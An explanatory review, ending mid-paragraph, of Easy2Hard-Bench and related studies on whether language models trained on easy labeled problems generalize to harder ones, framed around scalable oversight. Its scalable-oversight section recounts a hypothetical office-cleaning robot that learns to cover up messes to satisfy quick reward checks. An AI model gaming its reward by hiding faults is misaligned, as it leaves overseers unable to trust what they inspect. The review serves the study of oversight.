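# Easy2Hard-Bench and how easy-to-hard generalization weakens as the difficulty gap grows

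## Why easy training data matters and how difficulty is measured

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a standard set of problems for testing language models, each with a numerical difficulty score. It draws on six datasets. On three of them (competition math, grade-school math and chess), the researchers also trained models at one level of difficulty and tested them at the others. Training helped most on problems about as hard as the training problems, and it helped less as the difficulty gap grew.

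Training usually needs labels, meaning correct answers attached to the problems, and people can supply those reliably only for problems they can solve or check. Hard problems cost more to label, and the labels are worse. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues cite a case from physics in which people who hold a PhD or are working towards one can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized questions wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. It is therefore useful to know how well a model trained only on easier problems does on hard ones, which is called its easy-to-hard generalization.

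### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising an AI system on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early and narrower account of it, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained this way may learn to cover up messes.

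In that example, a person could judge the work given enough time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) does not assume this. It defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly defines it as accurate supervision for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The problem remains open. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

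Most of these techniques aim to make the human supervisor better, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). For example, one model might critique another's output or split a task into parts that a person can check. Strong easy-to-hard generalization would instead reduce the need for better supervisors, because a model trained on problems people can label would apply what it learned to problems they can't.

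How much this helps depends on the difficulty gap, which is how much harder the test problems are than the training problems. A model that can solve college physics problems after training on high-school physics is useful, but scalable oversight also concerns programs and arguments that no person can check, where the gap may be very wide. So it matters whether the benefit of easy training data holds steady or fades as the gap grows. Experiments can test this only indirectly, because researchers can score a model only on hard problems whose answers somebody already knows.

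### Labels that are wrong and labels that are missing

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI mainly studied a related problem they named weak-to-strong generalization, where a stronger model trains on unreliable labels from a weaker one. The weaker model represents people, and the stronger one represents a future system that surpasses them.

Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new problems, and then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the same large model on correct labels, and used its score as a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling the large model recovered when it learned from the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model reaches 70% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language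 tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2.

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform that weaker model. The researchers' explanation is that the strong model already absorbed much of the relevant knowledge during its initial training on vast amounts of text, so the labels need only draw that knowledge out. But the strong model can also learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors. When the researchers wrote the weak label into every prompt, which made copying trivial, the recovered share fell to almost nothing.

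In easy-to-hard generalization, every label is correct, but the labels cover only easy problems, so a gap remains between the training problems and the hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with training on wrong labels, and assumes that human supervision of easy tasks is generally of high quality. Suppose one teacher marks a whole exam and gets many of the hard questions wrong, while another marks only the easier first half and makes no mistakes. A student of the second teacher has no errors to copy, but may learn habits that work on the first half and fail on the rest.

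Real human supervision probably mixes the weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard setups. People label easy cases well and hard cases badly, which Burns and colleagues describe as one natural pattern of error in a weak supervisor. They also ran some easy-to-hard experiments and thought it unclear which setup would prove more relevant.

### From larger mazes to harder problems

The line of work that led to Easy2Hard-Bench began with puzzles. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones. Unlike an ordinary feed-forward network, which has a fixed number of layers, a recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly and can run for extra rounds at test time without new training.

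One task was to read a string of zeros and ones and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The networks trained on 32-digit strings. On 40-digit strings, they got 25% to 35% right when they ran for no more rounds than in training, and over 90% when they ran for more. Similarly, networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes with 20 rounds solved about half of the 13-by-13 mazes, and over 70% with five more rounds.

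Strings and mazes get harder as they get bigger, but the same procedure solves them at every size, which is presumably why extra rounds help so much. The third task was chess, where every board has 64 squares, so the researchers split the puzzles by rating instead of size, using 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 for training and 100,000 rated above that for testing. A higher-rated puzzle may require an idea that no easier puzzle did, and the same is true of problems from mathematics competitions. Difficulty in both domains therefore has to be measured by something other than size.

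Research on recurrent networks continues. *DART* (2026), for example, proposes a new way to train them to solve larger or less fully specified puzzles. Three of the 2021 authors, Avi Schwarzschild, Furong Huang and Tom Goldstein, later co-authored Easy2Hard-Bench, which tests easy-to-hard generalization in language models.

### How the models learn

The studies of language models differ in how they train, and a few terms recur.

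In supervised fine-tuning, a model that has finished its general training trains further on example problems with answers, until its output resembles those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces solutions, each solution receives a score, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. The score can come from people, from an automatic check of the final answer, or from an evaluator, a second model trained to score solutions (also called a reward model or verifier). The model that produces the solutions is then called the generator. Sun and colleagues see promise in evaluators because judging a solution is often easier than finding one.

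Zero-shot prompting involves no training. Researchers ask the model questions without giving it examples, and its score is the zero-shot baseline. If a model trained on easy problems fails to beat this baseline on hard ones, the training hasn't improved its performance on hard problems. In-context learning also leaves the model unchanged, but the prompt includes a few solved examples. Hase and colleagues count this as a form of training, while Ding and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in their training experiment.

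### Three ways to rate a problem

The simplest difficulty rating is a label from a person. Hase and colleagues sort American school science questions by grade, calling grades 3 to 5 easy and grade 8 hard, and they also use experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. Sun and colleagues use the five levels that come with the MATH collection of competition problems, and treat levels 1 to 3 as easy. These labels suit the oversight question, which depends on what people can do, but they are coarse. Two problems at the same level may differ a great deal in difficulty, and a study that splits its data into "easy" and "hard" cannot show what happens at each step in between.

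Human success rates give a finer scale. The organizers of the American Mathematics Competitions publish the percentage of participants who solved each problem, and a problem that 20% solved is plausibly harder than one that 60% solved, provided similar people attempted both. A problem that 60% of eighth-graders solve is much easier than one that 60% of finalists in a national contest solve.

Many datasets have no large-scale record of human attempts, so researchers use models' success rates to estimate difficulty. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ranked language models, kept question-by-question results for thousands of them. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used about 4,350 to 5,900 models for each of their six datasets, treating the models as students taking an exam.

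### Item response theory

Raw success rates mix up two things, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of whoever tried it. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, estimates both together from the record of who solved what. Ding and colleagues use a version that allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability that a given solver gets a given problem right, and c is the probability of getting it right by luck. For a question with four answer choices, c is 0.25. When the solver's ability equals the problem's difficulty, the exponential equals 1, the fraction is 0.75 / 2, and P is 0.25 + 0.375, or 62.5%. If the problem is two units harder, the exponential becomes exp(2), about 7.39, the fraction falls to 0.75 / 8.39, or about 0.09, and P is about 34%. P never drops below 25%, however hard the problem gets.

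The guessing term is useful in the second case, where a score of 34% looks like a modest success but blind guessing would already yield 25%. On a problem with no answer choices, where c is zero, the same solver would have a 50% chance in the first case and only 12% in the second.

Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known in advance, so the fitting procedure estimates them together, finding the values that best explain all the recorded successes and failures. A problem gets a high difficulty if even able solvers tend to miss it, and a solver gets a high ability by solving problems that most others miss. Estimating both together makes it possible to compare problems that different groups attempted, provided something links the groups, such as shared problems or an assumption about how their abilities compare.

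The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Ding and colleagues convert their final scores to a range from 0 to 1, so the "two units" in the example are units of the formula, not of the published ratings. The formula gives each solver a single ability, so a contestant who is brilliant at geometry and poor at algebra gets one number for both. It also assumes that every problem separates strong solvers from weak ones equally well. Richer versions of IRT relax that assumption, but Ding and colleagues tried several and found that the simple ones worked best on their data.

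### Glicko-2

This form of IRT assumes that a solver's ability is fixed. That is reasonable for a language model that is no longer being trained and acceptable for students taking an exam, but people who solve chess puzzles or programming problems online for years get better. Easy2Hard-Bench therefore uses Glicko-2, a rating system for players of competitive games, in those two domains.

Each attempt counts as a game between the solver and the problem. A success raises the solver's rating and lowers the problem's, and a failure does the reverse. An expected result barely changes either rating, while a beginner's success on a highly rated puzzle changes both a lot. After enough attempts, the puzzle's rating settles and serves as its difficulty. Lichess, the free chess site that supplied the puzzles, already rates them this way, and Ding and colleagues used its ratings after rescaling them.

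Glicko-2 improves on the Elo system, which dates from the early 1960s and treats every rating as equally precise. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) describes how Glicko-2 also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. A run of results that do not fit a player's rating raises the uncertainty, and steadier results lower it again. Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* explains that uncertain ratings typically change by large amounts, so a new puzzle's rating moves quickly toward the right level and changes little once established. Glicko-2 predicts the result of a game with the same S-shaped curve as IRT without guessing. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, adjusted for the uncertainty of the opponent's rating.

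### Hard for people, hard for models

A difficulty rating depends on whose results it is based on. Kordi and colleagues compared IRT difficulties from models with human measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps, and found little agreement in most datasets. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between IRT difficulty and answer length on MATH (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking, 0 none). The number of reasoning steps correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 on grade-school word problems and at −0.08 on MATH. Burns and colleagues similarly warn that chess puzzles people find easy can be hard for a model, and vice versa.

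Neither human nor model-based difficulty ratings suit every purpose. Human ratings show where reliable labels run out, which is the boundary that matters for scalable oversight. But if a model's gains from training depend on how hard the problems are for the model, human ratings may give similar scores to problems that differ greatly in difficulty for the model. A plot of performance against human-rated difficulty would then show the relationship less clearly.

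## What Easy2Hard-Bench tested and found

### Six rated datasets

Easy2Hard-Bench contains about 92,000 problems, more than 80% of them chess puzzles. Ding and colleagues built three of the six datasets from competitions and websites that publish how people did on each problem. The other three are existing tests for language models. They rated the difficulty of the problems in those tests using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

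| Dataset | Content | Problems | Source of the difficulty ratings | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | High-school math competitions | 3,975 | Contestants' results | Yes |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 7,663 | Contestants' results | No |
| Lichess | Chess puzzles | 76,763 | Players' results | Yes |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | Language models' results | Yes |
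| ARC | School science questions | 1,172 | Language models' results | No |
| Winogrande | Commonsense reasoning | 1,267 | Language models' results | No |

The AMC dataset is named after the American Mathematics Competitions, but it also includes problems from two harder contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. One of its easy problems, rated 0.134 on the difficulty scale from 0 to 1, is to find how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes if one needs 20 seconds per cupcake and the other needs 30. A problem rated 0.784 is to find how many different numbers a 16-by-16 table of integers can have if no row or column has more than four different numbers.

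To put problems from different contests on one scale, the researchers assumed that the students who enter a given level of contest are equally able every year. They compared contests using difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, so the AMC ratings depend partly on expert opinion. They also removed the answer choices from multiple-choice problems, so models had to produce answers that students could choose from a list.

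The researchers rescaled the ratings separately for each dataset, so ratings aren't comparable across datasets. A chess puzzle rated 0.299 is harder than about 71% of the puzzles, while a word problem rated 0.301 is harder than only about 30% of the GSM8K problems.

Easy2Hard-Bench tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and found that accuracy mostly fell as difficulty rose. The researchers take this as support for their difficulty ratings, but it is stronger support for the ratings that come from people. The ratings for GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande are already based on how often language models failed each problem, so a few more models would be expected to fail on the same problems.

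### The check against human judgment

Three of the datasets had difficulty ratings based only on models, so the researchers checked whether people agreed with them. Fifty undergraduate and graduate students each compared ten pairs of problems from each of these datasets. For each pair, they chose the problem they thought an average high-school graduate would be less likely to get right, without having to solve either one. The questionnaire had ten versions, each given to five participants, so the study covered 100 pairs per dataset with five votes on each pair.

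Ding and colleagues then compared the majority vote with the ratings. The two agreed on 94.2% of the GSM8K pairs, 73.7% of the ARC pairs and 73.4% of the Winogrande pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The comparison with human rankings was not an independent check, because Ding and colleagues had used human rankings to choose the models behind their difficulty ratings. In an appendix, they explain that for each dataset they searched the leaderboard for a subset of models whose average accuracy ranked the problems as closely as possible to the human rankings. They then reported how well the resulting ratings matched human rankings. With thousands of models to choose from and so few pairs to match, this kind of search can find a subset that agrees with the human votes partly by luck. A fair test would need votes on pairs that weren't used to select the models, and the researchers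 describe only one survey.

The choice of pairs also favored agreement between people and the ratings. The researchers drew only pairs in which the models' average accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points, then dropped any pair whose ratings differed by less than the larger of their two uncertainties. Both steps excluded close pairs, on which people and the ratings would disagree most often, so the percentages describe only problems that the ratings separate clearly.

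Given these advantages, agreement of about 74% on ARC and Winogrande is not impressive. Ding and colleagues suggest that difficulty is vaguer in these two datasets, and several participants complained that the pairs were hard to compare. But the researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate the problems, and they report that its ratings matched the human votes on 82.5% of the ARC pairs and 77.1% of the Winogrande pairs. This suggests that people's votes had some pattern that the leaderboard ratings didn't capture, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 Turbo was the better judge, because the two comparisons left out different pairs.

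None of this affects the training experiment much. The researchers didn't train any models on ARC or Winogrande, and the AMC and Lichess ratings come from human results. GSM8K is the only dataset in the experiment whose ratings come from models, and it had by far the best agreement.

### Training on one difficulty at a time

On GSM8K, for example, Ding and colleagues randomly set aside 359 of the 1,319 rated problems for testing. They split the other 960 into eight sets of 120. Seven were difficulty bins, ordered from easiest to hardest, and the eighth was a random mix of all difficulties.

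They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, separately on each set. Each training run went through its 120 problems three times, with OpenAI's default settings. That is a small amount of data, but OpenAI reported in its guide for this model that as few as 50 to 100 examples had led to clear improvements. The researchers then tested every resulting model on problems of all difficulties.

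Easy2Hard-Bench used the same model and method for AMC. The dataset came with 1,000 training problems and 2,975 test problems. The researchers swapped the two parts so that each training set could have about 372 problems, which left 1,000 for testing.

For chess, the researchers used a much smaller model with GPT-2's design. It had been trained on a million real Lichess games, none of which overlapped with the puzzles. The model represents each move as three units: the piece, the square it leaves and the square it reaches. An answer counted as correct only if all three were right. If the researchers divided the 71,763 training puzzles into eight sets as before, each set had almost 9,000 puzzles, about 75 times as many as each GSM8K set.

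The results are comparisons with the model that trained on the random mix. Its score is the mixed-difficulty baseline, and the researchers trained it twice and averaged the two scores to make it more stable. For test problems of a given difficulty,

gain = accuracy after training on one difficulty bin − accuracy after training on the random mix

Suppose the model trained on the random mix solves 40% of the hardest test problems. If a model trained on the hardest bin solves 45%, its gain is 5 points. If a model trained on the easiest bin solves 33%, its gain is −7 points.

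The gain compares training on one difficulty with training on a mix of difficulties, rather than with the model before fine-tuning, so it can be negative even when training helped. In this example, if that model solved only 25% of the hardest problems, training on easy problems would have helped a good deal, though less than training on the mix. The mix also includes some hard problems with correct answers, which people may be unable to supply.

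Finally, the researchers mapped the gains, with training difficulty on one axis, test difficulty on the other, and color showing the size of the gain. They had results for only seven training difficulties, so they filled in the gaps with a smooth surface that passes exactly through every measured value.

### A ridge where the difficulties match

On all three maps, the largest gains tend to lie along the diagonal, where the test problems are about as hard as the training problems. Ding and colleagues call this a "generalization ridge". The gains shrink as the difficulty gap grows, whether the training problems are easier or harder than the test problems.

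On AMC and GSM8K, models trained on the harder problems generalized much worse than the model trained on the mix. On GSM8K, the gain from training on a single difficulty shrank as that difficulty rose, so matching training difficulty to test difficulty helped most on easy problems. On the chess map, the ridge extended further, so training at one difficulty stayed useful over a wider range of puzzles.

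These findings have conflicting implications for which problems to label. The ridge is a reason to label problems about as hard as the ones the model will have to solve. But the poor results from the harder math problems suggest that labels for hard problems, which are the most expensive to get, may not help much on their own.

Those results may have been poor because the solutions were too short to teach a method. AMC solutions in the dataset average about 31 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the problems average about 100. If the researchers trained on these solutions, the training examples often contained little more than a final answer. The model could perhaps fill in the missing steps on an easy problem, but probably not on a hard one. The experiment did not test this explanation.

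It is also unclear why the ridge was wider in chess. The researchers mention the smaller model and its specialized way of representing moves. But the chess model probably also had far more training data, and the researchers had excluded every puzzle with an answer longer than one move, which may have made the hardest puzzles less different from the easiest. These all differed at once between the math and chess experiments, so any of them could be responsible.

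### How strong the evidence is

The paper shows the gains only as colors on the maps. It doesn't list them in a table or state the ridge's height in percentage points. A 20-point ridge would matter far more in practice than a 2-point one.

It also makes it hard to tell how much of the pattern is noise. Suppose the 359 GSM8K test problems are split by difficulty into seven groups of about 51. If a model solves 70% of one group, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 51), or about 6 percentage points. Each gain is the difference between two scores, so its standard error could be 8 or 9 points if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. It is probably smaller, because both models answered the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones. Still, a difference of a few points in one part of the GSM8K map could easily be chance.

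The other two datasets had larger test sets, and the same calculation gives a standard error of about 4 points for AMC and less than 2 for chess, which had 5,000 test puzzles. The chess map is therefore the most reliable of the three, although it comes from a small specialized model that is the least like the systems scalable oversight is about.

Results can also vary somewhat between fine-tuning runs, even with the same model and problems, but the researchers report only one run for each difficulty bin and no significance tests. NeurIPS, which published the paper, asks authors whether they report error bars. Ding and colleagues answered yes, but they pointed to a table of dataset sizes and a table of results from the human check, neither of which covers the training experiment.

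The smooth surface may make the maps look more certain than they are. Because it passes exactly through each measured value, it keeps any noise in them. A lucky training run would appear as a broad, gentle hill, just as a real effect would. Between the measured points, the surface can also rise above or dip below all of the measured values.

GSM8K's difficulty ratings are also imprecise. A word problem about the lengths of three movies is rated 0.584 ± 0.232, harder than about 70% of the dataset, and one about counting sheep and geese is rated 0.756 ± 0.329, harder than about 90%. The difference between the two ratings is smaller than the uncertainty of either, so many problems may be in the wrong bin. This would make neighboring bins more alike and flatten the ridge, so the true effect of the difficulty gap on GSM8K could be stronger than it appears on the map.

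The ridge is probably real despite all this. If chance decided which of the seven bins gave the best result at each test difficulty, the matching bin would do best only one time in seven. Noise in the mixed-difficulty baseline can't produce a ridge, because the researchers subtracted the same baseline from all seven scores at each test difficulty. An error in that baseline shifts all seven gains equally and leaves their order unchanged. The pattern also appeared in three datasets, with two very different models and with ratings from both people and machines. Kordi and colleagues later found it in a larger study.

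The more detailed claims are less certain. The shrinking gain at the hard end of GSM8K was measured on the smallest test set, with the least precise difficulty ratings. It is also unclear how far any of the results apply to newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already weaker than several of the models the researchers tested without training, and it is now several generations old.

### How the researchers interpret the results

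Ding and colleagues call the training experiment preliminary. Their main aim was to build the datasets, and they limited the experiment to supervised fine-tuning of relatively small models, leaving other methods for later work.

Ding and colleagues say that their GSM8K result agrees with Hase and colleagues, whose models got 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard training data from easy data. In both studies, harder training problems had limited value. The ridge is less encouraging for training on easy data. Ding and colleagues also criticize the earlier study for its coarse difficulty levels and its choice of difficulty measures.

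The researchers attribute the weak math results to large language models' difficulty generalizing from supervised fine-tuning on complex problems, which they say worsens as the problems get harder. They see a similar pattern in the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues. But the chess model was also trained by supervised fine-tuning, and its ridge was wider, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. A proper test would require training the same model on the same difficulty bins with a different method. The researchers leave open what kind of training would keep working as problems get harder.

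## The case that easy supervision carries far

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak-to-strong generalization happens because labels only have to draw out what a model already knows. The same may be true of easy training data. A model's general training only taught it to continue text, which contains wrong answers as well as right ones. A few solved problems in the prompt make correct answers the likely continuation. Grade-school problems might do this almost as well as college ones, because the examples don't have to teach the model any college physics.

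Hase and colleagues offer this elicitation explanation for their results, suggesting that easy examples may lead a model to answer from an internal representation of whether a statement is true. That representation would work the same way in every subject and at every difficulty. If they are right, the difficulty of the training problems should matter little, and a map like the one from Easy2Hard-Bench should be nearly flat.

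### Supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues used four question-answering datasets: ARC's school science questions, GSM8K's math word problems, high-school and college science and math questions from the MMLU exam collection, and StrategyQA's yes-or-no trivia questions, which require combining several facts. They measured difficulty by school grade, experts' ratings, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller models predicted the right answer, though they didn't use all seven measures on every dataset.

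Their main model was Llama-2-70b, an open model Meta released in 2023. In most tests, its prompt contained only eight or ten solved examples. In others, the researchers used 160 examples, either to fine-tune a small set of added weights or to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

Their measure of success is the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the improvement from hard training data that easy training data also gives:

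SGR = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

All three are scores on hard test problems, the first after training on easy problems, the second after training on hard problems, and the third with no training. Suppose a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training. Easy training then adds 8 points and hard training adds 10, so SGR is 80%.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. With examples in the prompt, it was 96% to 100% on ARC (depending on the difficulty measure), 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. Smaller versions of Llama 2 also recovered nearly the whole gap on MMLU.

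Most of these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is ±10 points for ARC sorted by grade, but ±59 for MMLU and ±93 for StrategyQA. For the last two, the researchers could not rule out an SGR of zero at the 5% level, although they call the results significant in the main text. The intervals are wide because the denominator of SGR is the benefit of hard training data, which is often small. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised Llama-2-70b's score on the full MMLU set only from 48% to 57%, so an error of a few points in any one score changes the ratio a lot.

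The clearest sign of elicitation comes from GSM8K, where eight examples raised the model's score from 5% to 56%. Eight word problems can't teach a model arithmetic, but they might just show it how to lay out an answer. The researchers tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA, using trivially simple questions in the same format as the real ones. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so they concluded that format alone could not explain their results. That variation also counts against the purest version of the elicitation explanation, in which the difficulty of the examples makes no difference.

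The researchers also could not check whether Llama 2's training data contained the test questions. If it did, the easy examples may have led the model to reproduce memorized answers, which would be impossible for a problem that nobody has solved.

### When easy labels are the better purchase

If easy labels are nearly as useful as hard ones, buying more easy labels may be better than buying fewer hard ones. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 20 college questions cost the same as 40 high-school questions. They trained linear probes on 10 to 320 examples and compared training sets of equal cost. The probes trained on easy sets did better on hard test problems more often than not.

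A second test used equal numbers of easy and hard labels but made errors twice as common in the hard ones. On MMLU, easy data worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are realistic for specialized questions, which even people with PhDs often get wrong.

The factor of two is an assumption in both tests, and it favors hard data when applied to scalable oversight. If nobody can label the hard problems reliably at any price, easy labels only need to work better than having no labels.

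### From third grade to college

Hase and colleagues, whose paper people usually cite for strong easy-to-hard generalization, also found that this generalization declines as the difficulty gap grows. They kept the college questions from MMLU as the test and put easier examples in the prompt. SGR was 74% with 8th-grade science questions and 57% with 3rd-grade ones, compared with 97% for high-school questions in the main experiment.

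Some of the fall from 97% to 74% may have nothing to do with difficulty, because the high-school questions come from MMLU and the grade-school questions from ARC. The fall from 74% to 57% happened within ARC, but it could be partly noise, given how wide the intervals are elsewhere in the study. The researchers say only that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap is large enough. Still, ten questions for eight-year-olds gave more than half the benefit of ten college questions.

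Burns and colleagues had said they were interested in leaps of about this size, from "3rd grade-level" supervisors to "12th grade-level" models. In their own easy-to-hard experiments, they fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, varied from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on all puzzles and on those rated 2,000 or higher. Average accuracy rose above the zero-shot baseline, and the benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or more, but on the hardest puzzles the fine-tuned models did no better than the baseline, and sometimes slightly worse.

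This fits poorly with the elicitation explanation. The models' general training included games between players rated 1,800 or higher, so they had plenty of relevant knowledge, but easy puzzles drew out the part that helps with easy and medium ones.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right. They trained models on equal-sized sets of examples, raising the maximum difficulty from one set to the next. Accuracy generally rose with the maximum difficulty, even though every label was correct, but large models trained only on easy examples often did well too.

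They also give a reason to expect worse results from future systems. Today's models learn from text by people who can solve the hard test problems, so easy examples draw out an ability that the training data openly demonstrated. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. Few if any texts demonstrate superhuman abilities, so a model that had them might hold them in a form that is harder to elicit.

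### Evaluators trained on easy problems

Sun and colleagues shifted the focus of easy-to-hard generalization from generators to evaluators. They trained the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions (7b and 34b) of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH competition problems. They then tested on 500 problems from all five levels.

Generators on their own scored slightly lower overall when trained only on easy problems than when trained on all levels. After supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by ChatGPT, the 34b generator scored 32.2% with easy problems only and 35.4% with all levels. With solutions from an early version of GPT-4, the difference was less than a point. These scores include the easy test problems, however. On levels 4 and 5 alone, the 7b generator scored 14.9% after training on easy problems, 13.7% after training on all levels and 15.3%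 after training only on hard problems. These three scores differ by at most four problems.

Sun and colleagues expected evaluators to generalize further. Many steps in a long solution, such as substituting a value or dividing both sides of an equation, also occur in easy problems. The researchers therefore trained evaluators on easy problems to judge whether each step, or the whole solution, was correct, and used them on hard problems in two ways.

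One was reranking, in which the generator writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the answer with the highest total score wins. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but reranking picks 15, because its scores add up to 1.7 rather than 0.5. Reranking 1,024 solutions per problem brought the 34b generator to 52.5%, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote over 256 solutions. The evaluator's advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder problems.

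The other was reinforcement learning. The generator practiced on problems from all five levels, but the researchers used known answers only for levels 1 to 3. On levels 4 and 5, the evaluator alone supplied the reward. This training raised the 7B model's score from 28.8% to 34.0%. The best earlier model of this kind, which had trained on all levels, scored 33.0%.

That headline figure mostly reflects easy problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5. The percentages imply a test of 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so the model solved 23 more easy problems and 3 more hard ones.

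The hard practice problems may not have been necessary. A different training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, reached the same scores using only easy problems. Its accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7% when the researchers added hard problems scored by the evaluator.

Better support for easy supervision comes from a weaker 7B generator, which started at 12.2% on the hard problems. Reinforcement learning with the easy-trained evaluator raised its score to 14.9%, while training only on hard problems with their true answers lowered it to 9.2%. The true answers may have been of little use because the model seldom solved a hard problem and so earned few rewards.

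Sun and colleagues repeated the reranking test on APPS, a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels. They trained a generator and an evaluator on introductory problems only, then used the evaluator to pick the best of 16 programs. The table shows the share of problems that the 34b model solved completely.

| APPS level | Test problems | One program, no evaluator | Evaluator's pick of 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
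|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100 | 21.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview | 300 | 6.0% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

On interview problems, the evaluator raised the number solved from 18 to 32. On competition problems, the number rose from 1 to 3, too few to say much about. One reason for the difference, shown in the last column, is that the generator produced a correct program for only 8 of the 100 competition problems, so even a perfect evaluator could not have raised the number solved above 8. The average share of test cases passed, which gives partial credit, rose from 19.4% to 25.8% on interview problems but only from 8.5% to 10.0% on competition problems, where a generator trained on all levels reached 11.3% without any evaluator.

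### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The models in these studies are several generations old, and later work on evaluators is mixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a lack of understanding of harder problems as a common weakness in evaluators trained on simple or medium ones.

*R-PRM* (2025) reports that most open evaluators known to have trained only on GSM8K and MATH scored between 10 and 40 out of 100 on the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. The best of these evaluators scored 50.7. The paper's own evaluator, which writes out its reasoning before judging a step, scored above 60 on every dataset outside its training domain.

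Reasoning models can judge hard solutions even without being trained as evaluators. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored between 73 and 78 on olympiad problems, depending on the prompt's wording. That fits the elicitation explanation, since the model already had the ability. But a larger reasoning model ranged from 40 to 65 on the same problems, so the ability was not always easy to draw out.

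Good results on easy problems are also a poor guide to which evaluators will do well on hard ones. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) found that most evaluators performed about equally well on 500 GSM8K problems, but its own evaluator did far better than the others on 675 olympiad problems.

These comparisons suggest that some evaluators trained on easy problems generalize to harder ones, but not all. They are not controlled tests of training difficulty, because the evaluators also differ in their underlying models, data and methods. They also do not directly contradict Sun and colleagues, because an evaluator that often misses the first wrong step can still improve a vote among hundreds of solutions.

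In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a small language model trained on easy Rubik's Cubes also solved some harder ones, but fewer as the gap in difficulty grew. The effect of the gap is clearer here because a cube's difficulty depends on the number of rotations used to scramble it. After training on cubes with up to three rotations, the model solved 58% of cubes with four rotations and 45% of those with five. After training on cubes with a single rotation, it solved 33% of cubes with two rotations and 12% of those with five.

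How hard an answer is to check is separate from how hard the problem is to solve, and it matters just as much for oversight. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a model as the evaluator during reinforcement learning and compared training on problems with easy-to-verify answers to training on problems with hard-to-verify answers. The hard-to-verify problems gave the better final score, 43.4% against 41.2%. With a simple rule-based checker, the easy-to-verify problems gave the better score, because the checker made more mistakes on the hard-to-verify ones.

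Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) present the most direct recent challenge to the elicitation explanation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear probe on very easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material. If training on easy examples identifies a model's general representation of truth, the probe should work on almost any material.

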